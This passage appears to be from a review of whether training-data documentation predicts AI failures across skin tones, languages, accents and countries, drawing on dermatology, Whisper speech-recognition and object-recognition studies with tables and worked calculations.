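| Model | Fall on SCIN, rescaled | Skin-tone gap, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer baseline | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| DermLIP | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| MONET | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| DINOv3 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The change of diseases still affects the cancer baseline more than skin tone does. Skin tone now appears to matter more for DermLIP and DINOv3, and the two factors matter about equally for MONET.

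But the skin-tone gaps are probably overestimates. Each is the highest score among three groups minus the lowest, which can't be negative, so random variation inflates it on average. A model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.65 for every group would show an average gap of about 0.11 by chance alone if each group had 66 test images, about as many as in this study, and a quarter of them showed cancers. That is close to the gaps the study reports. The reported 95% intervals, such as 0.03 to 0.28 for the baseline, aren't evidence that a gap exists, because they could not have extended below zero.

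The camera changed along with the diseases. As Dolphin and Knowles (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, the cancer baseline was trained on images taken through a dermatoscope, whereas SCIN consists of pictures that patients took themselves. The check on neighbouring images can't separate the effect of the camera from that of the diseases. DINOv3, which had no special training on skin but was trained on many ordinary photographs, beat the baseline on SCIN, as one would expect if the camera mattered.

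In both tests, the classifier also had labelled examples from the new dataset, including dark skin and the new diseases. A clinic that uses a model as supplied, without such examples, might see larger losses from either skin tone or unfamiliar diseases. The study is good evidence that a specialised cancer model is a poor starting point for general skin disease, but it can't show whether skin tone or disease mix is the bigger cause of failure.

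### More realistic images of skin cancer

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the 2019 International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) challenge, a public contest. In it, 64 teams submitted 129 algorithms that worked from images alone. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight diseases. The best algorithm scored 82.0% balanced accuracy on the Vienna test set, an established benchmark, and 58.8% on new Barcelona images, which the organisers had chosen to resemble ordinary clinical work more closely.

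Both hospitals had contributed training images, so a coverage statement listing the data's sources would have included Barcelona and given readers there no reason to worry.

Unfamiliar diseases explain only part of the drop in accuracy. The median algorithm's balanced accuracy was 0.68 on the Vienna images, 0.49 on the Barcelona images of diseases seen in training, and 0.42 when the test included diseases absent from training. Balanced accuracy gives every disease equal weight, so differences in how common the diseases were can't alone explain the drop from 0.68 to 0.49. The Barcelona images were harder to classify even within the same disease. For example, the leading algorithms correctly identified 83% of moles with brown pigment but only 35% of those without it, and scabs or crusts on a mole lowered accuracy just as much.

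The second drop comes mostly from how the score is averaged. Diseases missing from the training data formed a ninth class, on which the algorithms scored close to zero, and averaging in a zero for that class lowers the score from 0.49 to about 0.44. In a clinic, the effect would depend on how many patients had those diseases.

The leading 25 algorithms labelled 47% of the images of diseases missing from their training data as cancers, most often as basal cell carcinoma. These diseases were mainly harmless conditions such as scars, eczema and psoriasis, so many patients would have had unnecessary biopsies if doctors had followed the algorithms. The contest provided no evidence about skin tone because nobody had labelled it in the images.

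*NeuroPlast* (2026) reports a smaller test of a model trained only on the Vienna images. The model's accuracy fell from 81.7% on Vienna images to 65.2% on images from a Barcelona hospital, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Both hospitals are in Europe and both sets of images came from dermatoscopes, so someone comparing only country and equipment would have expected a smaller drop.

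*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot et al., *JAMA Dermatology*, 2026) tested newer systems, comparing three models with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases. The cases were chosen to include uncommon and difficult lesions, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The best model, a version of PanDerm that used only dermatoscope images, classified 72.2% of cases correctly into nine diagnostic categories. Physicians with more than ten years of dermatoscope experience scored 74.2%, and an older neural network scored 56.7%.

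PanDerm separated malignant from benign lesions with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. But the most experienced physicians were slightly better than the model at naming the disease and missed fewer cancers. A hospital that looked only at the balanced accuracy for malignancy would have thought the model was better than these physicians.

A version of PanDerm that also used ordinary photographs and patient information did worse, at 66.3%. Anriot and colleagues suspect that its training photographs were close-ups, whereas the test photographs showed lesions from further away. The cancers that both versions missed seemed to be mainly on the hands and feet, and the researchers suggest public training data may contain too few melanomas there. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, notes that most of the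 patients were of European origin and few had dark skin. The study therefore can't show whether the newer models have a skin-tone gap.

### A forecast from a list of diseases

A small study in Spanish general practice comes closest to testing a product in use. *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis* (Escalé-Besa, Yélamos and colleagues, 2023) followed 100 consecutive patients who saw a doctor in central Catalonia about a skin problem. The doctors made a diagnosis, then ran a photograph through Autoderm, a commercial product that recognises 44 skin diseases. Autoderm's first suggestion was right for 39% of patients. The doctors' first diagnosis was right for 64%, and a remote dermatologist's was right for 72%.

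Eighteen patients had a disease that was not on Autoderm's list, such as scabies or a fungal nail infection, so the product could not have been right about them. Among the other 82, its first suggestion was correct 48% of the time, close to the 49.3% it had scored on its developer's test data. With so few patients, the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the missing diseases account for most of the product's lower accuracy on these patients. Skin tone is an unlikely cause, since 95 of the 100 patients had skin type II or III.

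A clinic could have made this forecast from documentation and its own records. It would multiply the share of its patients whose disease is on the list by the accuracy on the developer's test:

0.82 × 49.3% ≈ 40%

The observed figure was 39%. The 82% comes from the same patients, so this is a check on the method, not a true forecast. The study also reports that the 44 diseases make up 90% of skin consultations in the general population. A clinic using that figure would have predicted 44%, which is also within the margin of error.

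The method ignores diseases that are on the list but hard to recognise. With the model's accuracy for each disease, a clinic could do better by calculating

expected accuracy = Σ q_d × accuracy_d

where q_d is the share of its patients with disease d. The training mix alone is not enough for this calculation, because some rare diseases are easy to recognise and some common ones are hard. Nor would the calculation have predicted the fall in Barcelona, where lesions with the same diagnosis looked different.

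### Why skin tone and disease mix are hard to separate

For the clinics in these studies, a count of training cases for each disease would have been a more useful warning than a breakdown by skin tone. In Catalonia, a note that the training data was mostly light skin would have been falsely reassuring. At Stanford, the disease mix explained a substantial part of the loss in performance, and a warning about dark skin would have applied to few patients. These studies don't rule out skin tone as a cause of failure elsewhere, since none of the clinics had many dark-skinned patients.

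Patients' skin tones and diseases often both change when a model moves to a new clinic. Kinyanjui and colleagues explain that public collections of skin images come mostly from lighter-skinned populations because the diseases they focus on are much more common in those populations. A collection built to detect skin cancer will therefore contain mostly light skin. Clinics with darker-skinned patients and few resources often see more eczema, ringworm, impetigo and scabies, which cancer collections largely leave out.

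A model can therefore appear to be biased by skin tone when it isn't. Suppose it correctly diagnoses 80% of tumours and 40% of infections and rashes, whatever the patient's skin tone. If tumours account for 75% of light-skinned patients' visits and 25% of dark-skinned patients' visits, and infections and rashes account for the rest, its accuracy will be 70% for the first group and 50% for the second. Someone who read in the documentation that the training data included little dark skin would have predicted this gap, but for the wrong reason. The gap comes from the mix of diseases, so adding more pictures of moles on dark skin would not close it.

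Research on how skin lesions look has the same problem. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, find it difficult to tell whether apparent differences between skin tones come from pigmentation, the mix of lesions, their place on the body, how the images were taken or which patients were included. For example, melanoma of the palms, soles and nails makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin, so a model trained on few such cases may miss more cancers in these patients even if skin colour itself causes no difficulty.

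Separate counts of diseases and skin tones would not show how often each disease appears on each skin tone. A dataset could be 30% dark skin and 30% infections without a single infection on dark skin. A clinic would need a table that counts each disease within each skin-tone group, and test results broken down the same way. Kunwor and colleagues could not measure how skin tone affects accuracy on unfamiliar diseases because their datasets did not label patients by both skin tone and disease under a single set of diagnoses.

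## Do documented hours, languages and accents predict who is misheard?

Coverage statements are easier to test in speech recognition than in dermatology, because developers can count the hours of audio in each language and any fluent speaker can check a transcript. The documented hours predict fairly well which languages a system will transcribe badly. Documentation is much less useful for accents and dialects within a language, which developers seldom count.

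### Hours and errors in Whisper

The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). It compares the hours of transcribed training audio in each language with Whisper's word error rate on Fleurs, a set of sentences read aloud in 102 languages. OpenAI didn't train Whisper on Fleurs, so this was external validation, although read sentences are easier to transcribe than most everyday speech.

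On logarithmic scales, the relationship is close to a straight line. The squared correlation is 0.83, so differences in hours account for 83% of the variation between languages in the logarithm of the error rate. The error rate halves for every sixteenfold increase in hours, which means that

error ∝ hours^(−1/4)

because 16^(−1/4) = 1/2. Whisper's training data has 4,278 hours of Polish and 266 of Norwegian, a ratio of almost exactly 16. The error rate for Polish is 5.4%, so the rule predicts 10.8% for Norwegian. The actual figure is 9.5%.

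The paper gives both hours and error rates for 68 languages, which is enough to test whether the hours predict the error rates. For this test, less than 100 hours could count as thin coverage and an error rate above 20% as failure.

| | Error above 20% | Error of 20% or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 hours | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 100 hours or more | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| Total | 32 | 36 | 68 |

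The reader would have caught 30 of the 32 failures, and 30 of the 37 warnings (81%) would have been right, compared with a base rate of 47%. Of the 31 well-covered languages, only Hebrew and Urdu failed. None of the dermatology studies shows documentation predicting failure nearly this well.

These cut-offs are round numbers picked after the results were known, which makes the test less strict than it should be. Results are similar with harsher cut-offs of 10 hours and 50%, where the documented hours predict all 12 failures and 12 of 19 warnings are correct. An informed person who had never seen the hours would also have expected a system trained on web audio to handle German better than Lao, so only part of the predictive success can be credited to the document.

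### Languages that don't fit the line

A line fitted to the 68 languages is roughly

error ≈ 61% × hours^(−0.26)

and the typical miss is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the line gives 10%, about two-thirds of languages with that many hours should have error rates between 7% and 15%. Some are much further off.

| Language | Hours | Error on the line | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
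| Ukrainian | 697 | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Vietnamese | 691 | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| Hebrew | 688 | 11.5% | 27.1% |
| Korean | 7,993 | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Galician | 8.9 | 35.1% | 15.4% |
| Telugu | 4.3 | 42.2% | 99.0% |

OpenAI's researchers noticed that many of the languages with unexpectedly high errors, such as Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data. They suggest that Whisper may learn less about these languages from its training on other languages, that its way of splitting text into units may suit them poorly, or that data quality may vary.

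By contrast, Whisper transcribes Galician about as well as Korean, though Galician has roughly a nine-hundredth as much training audio. Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, which together have nearly 20,000 hours. In terms of the formula from Rolf and colleagues, the pooled data contains much of what a model needs for Galician, so Galician's own hours are a poor guide to accuracy.

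Spelling also affects error rates. *OWLS* (2025), a study of how multilingual speech models improve with size and data, found only a moderate correlation between the amount of training data and error across the 102 Fleurs languages. Languages spelled much as they sound, such as Spanish and Italian, often had lower error rates with less data than English and French. Whisper's results fit this pattern, with an error rate of 4.0% for Italian, which had 2,585 hours of training data, and 8.3% for French, which had 9,752 hours.

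Predictions based on documented hours also depend on whether the audio is correctly labelled. OpenAI also trained Whisper to translate speech into English, and the squared correlation between hours of translation data and translation quality was only 0.24. Welsh appeared to have about 9,000 hours of this data, more than French or Spanish, yet Whisper translated it badly. The researchers inspected the data and found that most of it was English audio with English captions, which their software had misidentified as Welsh. They suspect that such errors partly explain the weak correlation.

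### Newer multilingual systems

Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) extends the comparison to more than 1,600 languages. It uses character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added characters instead of words. This rate is usually lower than the word error rate for the same transcript. The table shows how many languages the largest model transcribed with a character error rate below 10%.

| Labelled training audio | Languages | Error below 10% |
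|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

Predicting failure for every language with under 10 documented hours would have identified 351 of the 404 failures (87%). Of the languages flagged this way, 64% failed, compared with 24% of all languages. So documented hours still help predict failure in a system released three years after Whisper.

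The tests were not equally hard, so the table does not establish that ten hours is enough. Results for many languages come from a collection of clear recordings with only a handful of speakers per language. Meta's newly collected recordings, which average about ten hours per language, are noisier and more spontaneous. Languages with few hours probably did worse partly because their test recordings were harder.

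Thirteen languages were in both the older data and the new recordings. When tested on the new recordings in these languages, a model trained without the new recordings got 39.5% of characters wrong, compared with 11.5% for a model trained with them. So a language's inclusion in the older data did not guarantee good results on natural speech.

Among languages with little data, hours predict error rates even less well. Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, and Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria, each have 7.6 hours of training audio, but the largest model's error rate is 5.6% for Dhivehi and 38.9% for Eloyi.

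The hours in a dataset are also not the hours a model learns from. Developers often repeat audio from small languages during training so that large ones don't swamp them. Within each source of data, Meta's researchers chose a language with probability

p ∝ (n/N)^β

where n is the language's hours, N is the total and β is a setting between 0 and 1. If one language has 1,000 times as many hours as another, the model hears it 1,000 times as often when β is 1, about six times as often when β is 0.25, and equally often when β is 0. In a trial with a smaller model, the average error for languages with under 10 hours was 26.4% with no adjustment and 21.1% when every source and language had equal weight. The two versions would have identical coverage statements.

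The source of the recordings had a larger effect. Meta's researchers trained one model on a single collection that included every Fleurs language and another on several collections, leaving Fleurs itself out of both. The error on Fleurs was 35.7% for the first model and 21.0% for the second, though a list of languages would not have distinguished them.

Two studies of Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, show that error rates can differ widely for the same number of hours of training data. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), a version of Whisper fine-tuned on 200 hours had a word error rate of 32.4%. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), the error rate after 200 hours was 9.8%. Differences in the recordings and tests may well explain most of this gap, but an hours count leaves out such details.

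Adding data within one language also lowered error rates less than the comparison between languages would suggest. In the second study, going from 50 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate from 12.5% to 7.7%, whereas the Whisper rule predicts 5.9%. In the first study, error rates for some languages hardly fell with more data, and the rate for Ewe, spoken in Ghana and Togo, stayed above 30% even with 100 hours.

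All these error rates come from test recordings. Health workers in Nigeria already use Meta's system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, where background noise, medical terms and several people talking at once could make errors much more frequent.

### Accents and dialects within a language

Whisper's documentation doesn't break down its 438,218 hours of English by accent or dialect, so evidence about differences between English speakers has to come from tests. The study that drew most attention to these differences, *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, is now mainly of historical interest. In it, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Race alone didn't explain the gap. Black speakers from Rochester, New York,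 had error rates comparable to those of white speakers, as Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Documentation that gave only the share of Black speakers in the training data wouldn't show this regional difference.

Newer systems make far fewer errors. OpenAI compared Whisper with an earlier model trained on audiobooks, using interviews from CORAAL, a collection of regional African American speech. Both models had an error rate of 2.7% on audiobooks. On the interviews, the older model's error rate was 35.6% and Whisper's was 16.2%, a reduction of 54.5%. The average reduction across every test set except the audiobooks was similar, at 55.2%, so Whisper's more varied training data seems to have helped with difficult recordings in general. The CORAAL test had no matched white speakers, so it can't show whether the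 racial gap narrowed.

Herron and colleagues used Fair-Speech, a set of spoken commands from 593 people in the United States, to test Whisper and two models fine-tuned on much smaller collections, one of audiobooks and one of volunteers' recordings. Black native English speakers had the highest error rates of the main groups in all three models. Correctly predicting this would not have helped anyone choose between the models, even though their training data was very different.

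A Dutch experiment shows more clearly what coverage can and can't predict, because the researchers knew exactly who was in the training data. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), Patel, Hutiri and colleagues trained a recogniser from scratch on about 430 hours of speech from adult native speakers of Dutch, then tested it on other groups. The table shows word error rates on speech read aloud for the version of the recogniser with the lowest average error.

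| Speakers | In the training data? | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Native adults | Yes | 6.9% |
| Native teenagers | No | 18.4% |
| Native speakers over 65 | No | 25.7% |
| Native children | No | 35.0% |
| Non-native teenagers | No | 49.6% |
| Non-native adults | No | 57.5% |

A reader of the documentation could have predicted that all five missing groups would fare worse than native adults, and they did, though part of the gap may come from the recordings, since the native adults were reading broadcast news. Error rates among the five groups range from 18.4% to 57.5%, but all five have an allocation of zero, so a reader of the coverage statement would have no reason to worry more about non-native adults than about native teenagers.

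Patel and colleagues also fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on the same 430 hours. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 7.8% for native adults reading aloud, but rose slightly, from 58.1% to 60.8%, for non-native adults. The gap grew from 41 to 53 percentage points. A hospital or call centre that fine-tunes a general model on its own recordings may widen gaps in the same way, and the original model card wouldn't show it.

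### More speakers or more accents?

If documents rarely count accents, one remedy is to record how many the data contains. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) tested whether accent diversity or the number of speakers matters more for how well a model recognizes accents absent from its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on small amounts of English, Spanish or Mandarin speech.

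The first experiment kept the training audio at five hours in total and varied the number of speakers, all with the same accent. For English, the training speakers were American and the test speakers had Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese as their first language. Going from one training speaker to 15 lowered the character error rate from 19.8% to 15.6%. The rate also fell for Spanish, from 8.7% to 7.4%, and for Mandarin, from 23.1% to 21.3%.

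Adding recordings from a single American speaker, up to 40 hours in total, steadily improved results on American speech, but the error on non-native speech stayed at about 20%.

Next, the researchers kept the number of speakers and hours fixed and replaced some speakers with people who had other accents. For English, they started with 20 Americans who spoke for an hour each and swapped in up to four others, such as an Irish and a British speaker. The error on non-native accents fell at first and then rose. Spanish followed the same pattern, and Mandarin showed no benefit.

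These results apply to small training sets of 20 hours at most. Each added accent came from one person, and the added English accents were all native, while the test accents were all non-native. A larger or better-chosen mix might have helped more. The English test had only six speakers, one for each first language. The test accents were always absent from the training data, so the study did not test whether recordings of an accent help a system recognise that accent.

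Even so, the findings are a good reason for documentation to report the number of speakers for each language or dialect. "20 hours of American English" could come from one narrator or 20 people, and models trained on the two datasets would probably perform very differently on unfamiliar voices.

The distribution of hours among speakers belongs next to the count, because one person can dominate. Suppose one narrator supplies 15 of the 20 hours and ten others supply half an hour each. The dataset has 11 speakers, but by the formula used earlier for countries, the effective number is

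1 / (0.75² + 10 × 0.025²) ≈ 1.8

which is a much better description of how varied the voices are.

### The speaker's first language

Speech recognisers may misunderstand non-native speakers more often because the training data has too few people with their accent, or because their first language has shaped their English in ways that are hard for a system built around native speech. *Training and Typological Bias in ASR Performance for World Englishes* (Chan, Choe and colleagues, 2022) sets out these competing explanations. In their review of earlier work, Patel and colleagues also mention a finding that recognisers did better on non-native speakers whose first language doesn't use tones to distinguish words than on those whose first language does.

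In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) measured this kind of influence more generally. They scored each first language by its distance from English, from 0 for identical languages to 100 for unrelated ones, and compared the scores with the error rates of four recent models on six collections of English speech. In five of the collections, errors generally increased with distance. In linear regressions, distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation in errors.

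In an analysis of one Whisper model that combined the collections and allowed for differences between them, the expected error rate was about 50% higher for each unit of distance. If the researchers rescaled distance to run from 0 to 1, as they did in their other regressions, one unit is the difference between the nearest and furthest languages.

In Fair-Speech, the sixth collection, the models had lower error rates for speakers whose first language was further from English. Cheng and colleagues asked four people to listen to the recordings and say whether each speaker was native. The listeners were right only 58.8% of the time, so many of the non-native speakers may have had only slight accents. Herron and colleagues' analysis suggests that the average error rate for native speakers was also higher because they included the Black Americans for whom the models had the highest error rates.

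Anyone can look up linguistic distance without access to the training data, which is a practical advantage over a coverage statement. It also helps explain why some groups with no coverage are misheard more often than others. But it is the same for every model, so it is a more precise version of the informed guess that documentation has to improve on. It also doesn't account for how long someone has spoken English or how well.

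Cheng and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations separate speakers by first language, more strongly in deeper layers. Under Alloula and colleagues' latent separation hypothesis, this would make errors more sensitive to the mix of first languages in the training data. Cheng and colleagues did not retrain a model with a different mix, so the idea remains untested for accents.

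### How reliable are the measured gaps?

A forecast can look wrong because the test was poor. Studies conflict even on basic facts, such as whether speech recognisers work better for men or women. Herron and colleagues attribute much of this conflict to how researchers build and analyse their tests.

In Fair-Speech, for example, men's error rate was about twice that of women, but the men were also much more likely to be Black. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women who matched on the other recorded traits, there was no longer a consistent gap. Without that comparison, a reader might have looked for an imbalance between men and women in the training data.

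They recommend calculating each speaker's error rate first and then averaging over speakers. Suppose one person in a group has 90 recordings and a 10% error rate, and the other nine people each have 10 recordings and a 30% error rate. The average over people is 28%, but the average over recordings is only 20% because one person made half of them.

The number of speakers also limits how small a gap a test can detect. To compare two groups, a researcher needs roughly

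n = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

speakers in each, where δ is the gap, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and the z values depend on how often the researcher is willing to raise a false alarm or miss a real gap. With common choices for a two-sided test, (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.8. If σ is 15 percentage points and the gap is 10, each group needs about 35 speakers. A gap of 5 points would require about 140. Extra recordings from the same people help only slightly, because they don't reduce the differences between people.

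Many accent tests fall well short of this. L2-ARCTIC, a widely used collection of non-native English and the source of Yong and colleagues' English test, has 24 speakers, four for each of six first languages. It can show that non-native speakers as a whole are misheard more often, but an apparent difference between its Korean and Vietnamese speakers might come from one person who mumbles.

The measured gap between languages also depends on how errors are scored. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two models that transcribe speech into phonetic symbols. Under the standard score, the average error was 41.5% for three languages with plenty of data and 56.5% for eight with less. When they stopped counting substitutions between similar sounds as errors, the first average fell to 28.0% but the second only to 56.3%, so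 the relative gap grew from 36% to about 100%. The new rule prioritised English sounds and may have counted harmless variation in other languages as errors, so some of the increase may have come from the scoring rather than the models.

### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes adds words that the speaker never said. Wrong and missing words together can't exceed the number of words spoken, so a word error rate above 100% means the transcript also contains added words. On Fleurs, the largest Whisper model had error rates of 140.3% for Amharic and 156.5% for Sindhi, neither of which is in the list of transcribed training audio. For every 100 words of Sindhi, the transcripts must have contained at least 56 extra ones. A reader of the coverage statement could have expected trouble with these languages.

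Poor coverage doesn't explain invented text in English, which has the best coverage of any language. During development, OpenAI's researchers noticed that Whisper often added plausible but wrong names for the people speaking. Many transcripts in the training data included speakers' names, so the model had learned to supply a name even when nothing in the audio indicated it. The researchers fixed this by briefly training the model on transcripts without speakers' names. A breakdown of the speakers by country or accent would not have revealed that the transcripts contained these names.

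*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examines more serious inventions by Whisper. The researchers ran the model on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and of a comparison group without it. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people. Inventions were more common in recordings with long silences, which are typical of speech with aphasia. They can be harder to spot than ordinary mistakes because the sentences are often fluent.

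OpenAI had warned in Whisper's model card that transcripts might include text nobody had spoken, and had advised against using the model in high-risk settings such as decision-making. The warning accurately described the type of failure, unlike the coverage figures on the same card. But it gave no rate and didn't mention silence or people with speech disorders, so a hospital could not have used it to estimate how many of its transcripts would be affected.

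The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had nonetheless started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe conversations with patients. These figures don't measure how often invented text ended up in medical records. That would be difficult to find out because Nabla's tool deleted the original audio, so doctors had no recording to check the transcripts against.

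## Does the country mix of an image dataset predict where object recognition fails?

Object recognition software names the things in a photograph, such as a stove or a bar of soap. The country mix of an image dataset only partly predicts where this software fails. Two studies from 2017 and 2019 showed that well-known image datasets came mostly from North America and Europe and that recognition was often worse elsewhere. Later tests confirm the poor results for Africa and for low-income homes, but country shares predict performance poorly in other regions and don't account for household income.

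### The studies behind the claim

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated the country mix of two public datasets that developers often reuse, ImageNet (14 million labelled photographs) and Open Images (about 9 million). They could identify the country for about 2 million of the Open Images photographs and a smaller fraction of ImageNet. Among those photographs, the United States supplied 32% of Open Images and about 45% of ImageNet. India supplied about 2% of each and China 1%.

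The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of their own community that matched certain labels. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labeled Indian bridegrooms as chain mail. In a comparison of web photographs from different countries, a classifier trained on Open Images gave consistently high scores to American bridegrooms, but its scores for bridegrooms in Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely.

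For some other labels, scores were similar across countries. Shankar and colleagues took this to mean that the training data covered those labels better. But they don't report how many images each label has from each country, so the scores may be similar because what those labels depict looks alike everywhere.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial services, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and one model trained only on public data. The test used 20,455 photographs of 117 kinds of household item from the Dollar Street collection. For each photograph, people judged whether any of a system's top five answers matched the label.

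Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. All six systems labeled a bar of soap photographed in Nepal as some kind of food.

DeVries and colleagues partly blame the geography of training data, and their maps show that public datasets have few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. But they didn't have the training data of the five commercial services, so they compared the country mix of some datasets with the errors of systems trained on others. That can't show whether a dataset's country mix predicts the errors of a system trained on it. The errors also come from a benchmark test of February 2019 software, although customers were using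 the services at the time.

### Two collections of household photographs

Professional and volunteer photographers made Dollar Street to show how families live at different incomes. It has 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, each labeled with the family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The countries are unevenly represented. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, count 45 photographs from Canada and 4,704 from India.

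In a more controlled study, *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object, and collected 61,940 pictures in roughly equal numbers from six regions. They asked for sharp, well-lit pictures in which the object was unobstructed and filled at least a quarter of the frame.

Dollar Street is the better test of real homes and, unlike GeoDE, records income. GeoDE gives a fairer comparison between regions because its photographs are alike in most other ways. But its instructions exclude many of the conditions that make household objects hard to recognise, and three or four countries supply most of the pictures in each region.

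The table shows accuracy on GeoDE for OpenAI's CLIP and for a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. "Americas" here means mainly Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

| Region | CLIP | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| Americas | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% |

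The gap between Europe and Africa is about 7 points for both. Gaps for single objects are much larger. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe and 60% in Africa. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that for 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region fell outside the range expected from chance. This was still true of 21 objects after they corrected for testing so many. A reader could not have predicted the low accuracy on stoves in East Asia from a breakdown of the training data by country.

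### Country profiles from captions

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) inferred the country mix of web datasets from captions instead of web addresses or user profiles. They sampled captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as a house, a kitchen or a flag. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the place names, looked up matching places in a geographical database, and then used Gemini again to choose the most likely country. This last step matters for names like Cambridge, a city in both England and Massachusetts. They used another program to discard pictures that didn't show the thing in the caption.

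The researchers tested the method on 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand. 91% of the countries it assigned were correct, and it found 93% of the countries in the hand labels.

In three large datasets with English captions, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that had a location, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In one of the datasets, Re-LAION, 15 countries supplied 77% of these captions. Twelve of the top 15 countries were the same in all three datasets, so their country mixes would hardly help anyone choose between models trained on them.

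The profiles are also least complete for ordinary household things. They would be most useful there, because tests such as Dollar Street consist of such things. Between 55% and 58% of the English captions gave no location, but the figure was over 80% for kitchens and about 20% for flags. People tend to mention a location when the picture is about that location.

A country can also have a large share of the pictures without much variety among them. Norway has more pictures than Mexico in Re-LAION, but they are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges. Across countries, the rank correlation between the number of pictures and their variety averaged 0.54.

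Basu and colleagues checked the profile against one model, Stable Diffusion 1.3, an image generator trained on the English part of LAION. They used it to generate pictures of each thing in each country. The pictures looked fairly realistic but captured almost none of the variety in real photographs on any continent, including the well-covered ones. Stereotypes differed by country. For example, generated cars in India looked old and run-down, although the real photographs showed all sorts of cars. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four other generators, which made India, Nigeria and Colombia look poorer and more worn than the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

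Those tests concern generated pictures, not recognition, but the caption shares can be roughly compared with the GeoDE results. A reader who saw shares of 3.8% for Africa and 1.8% for South America would expect weak recognition in both. That prediction would have been right for Africa, CLIP's worst region, but wrong for the Americas, which were second best and only 1.4 points behind Europe. The shares would also have given little warning about East Asia, CLIP's second-worst region, because Asia had 16.7% of the located captions in Re-LAION.

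This comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so the shares come from similar datasets, and Mexico presumably counts towards North America in the caption profile. The result for the Americas is still plausible. Many objects in Latin American homes may look enough like those in American and Spanish homes that a model can learn them from the pooled data, much as Whisper does with Galician.

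### Country or income?

The differences between regions in Dollar Street are partly differences in income. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of photographs for each combination of region and income level, as follows.

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
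| Africa | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Asia | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| The Americas | 9% | 57% | 33% |
| Europe | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing Africa with Europe in this collection largely means comparing poor homes with richer ones. CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones, and Gustafson and colleagues found similar gaps between regions.

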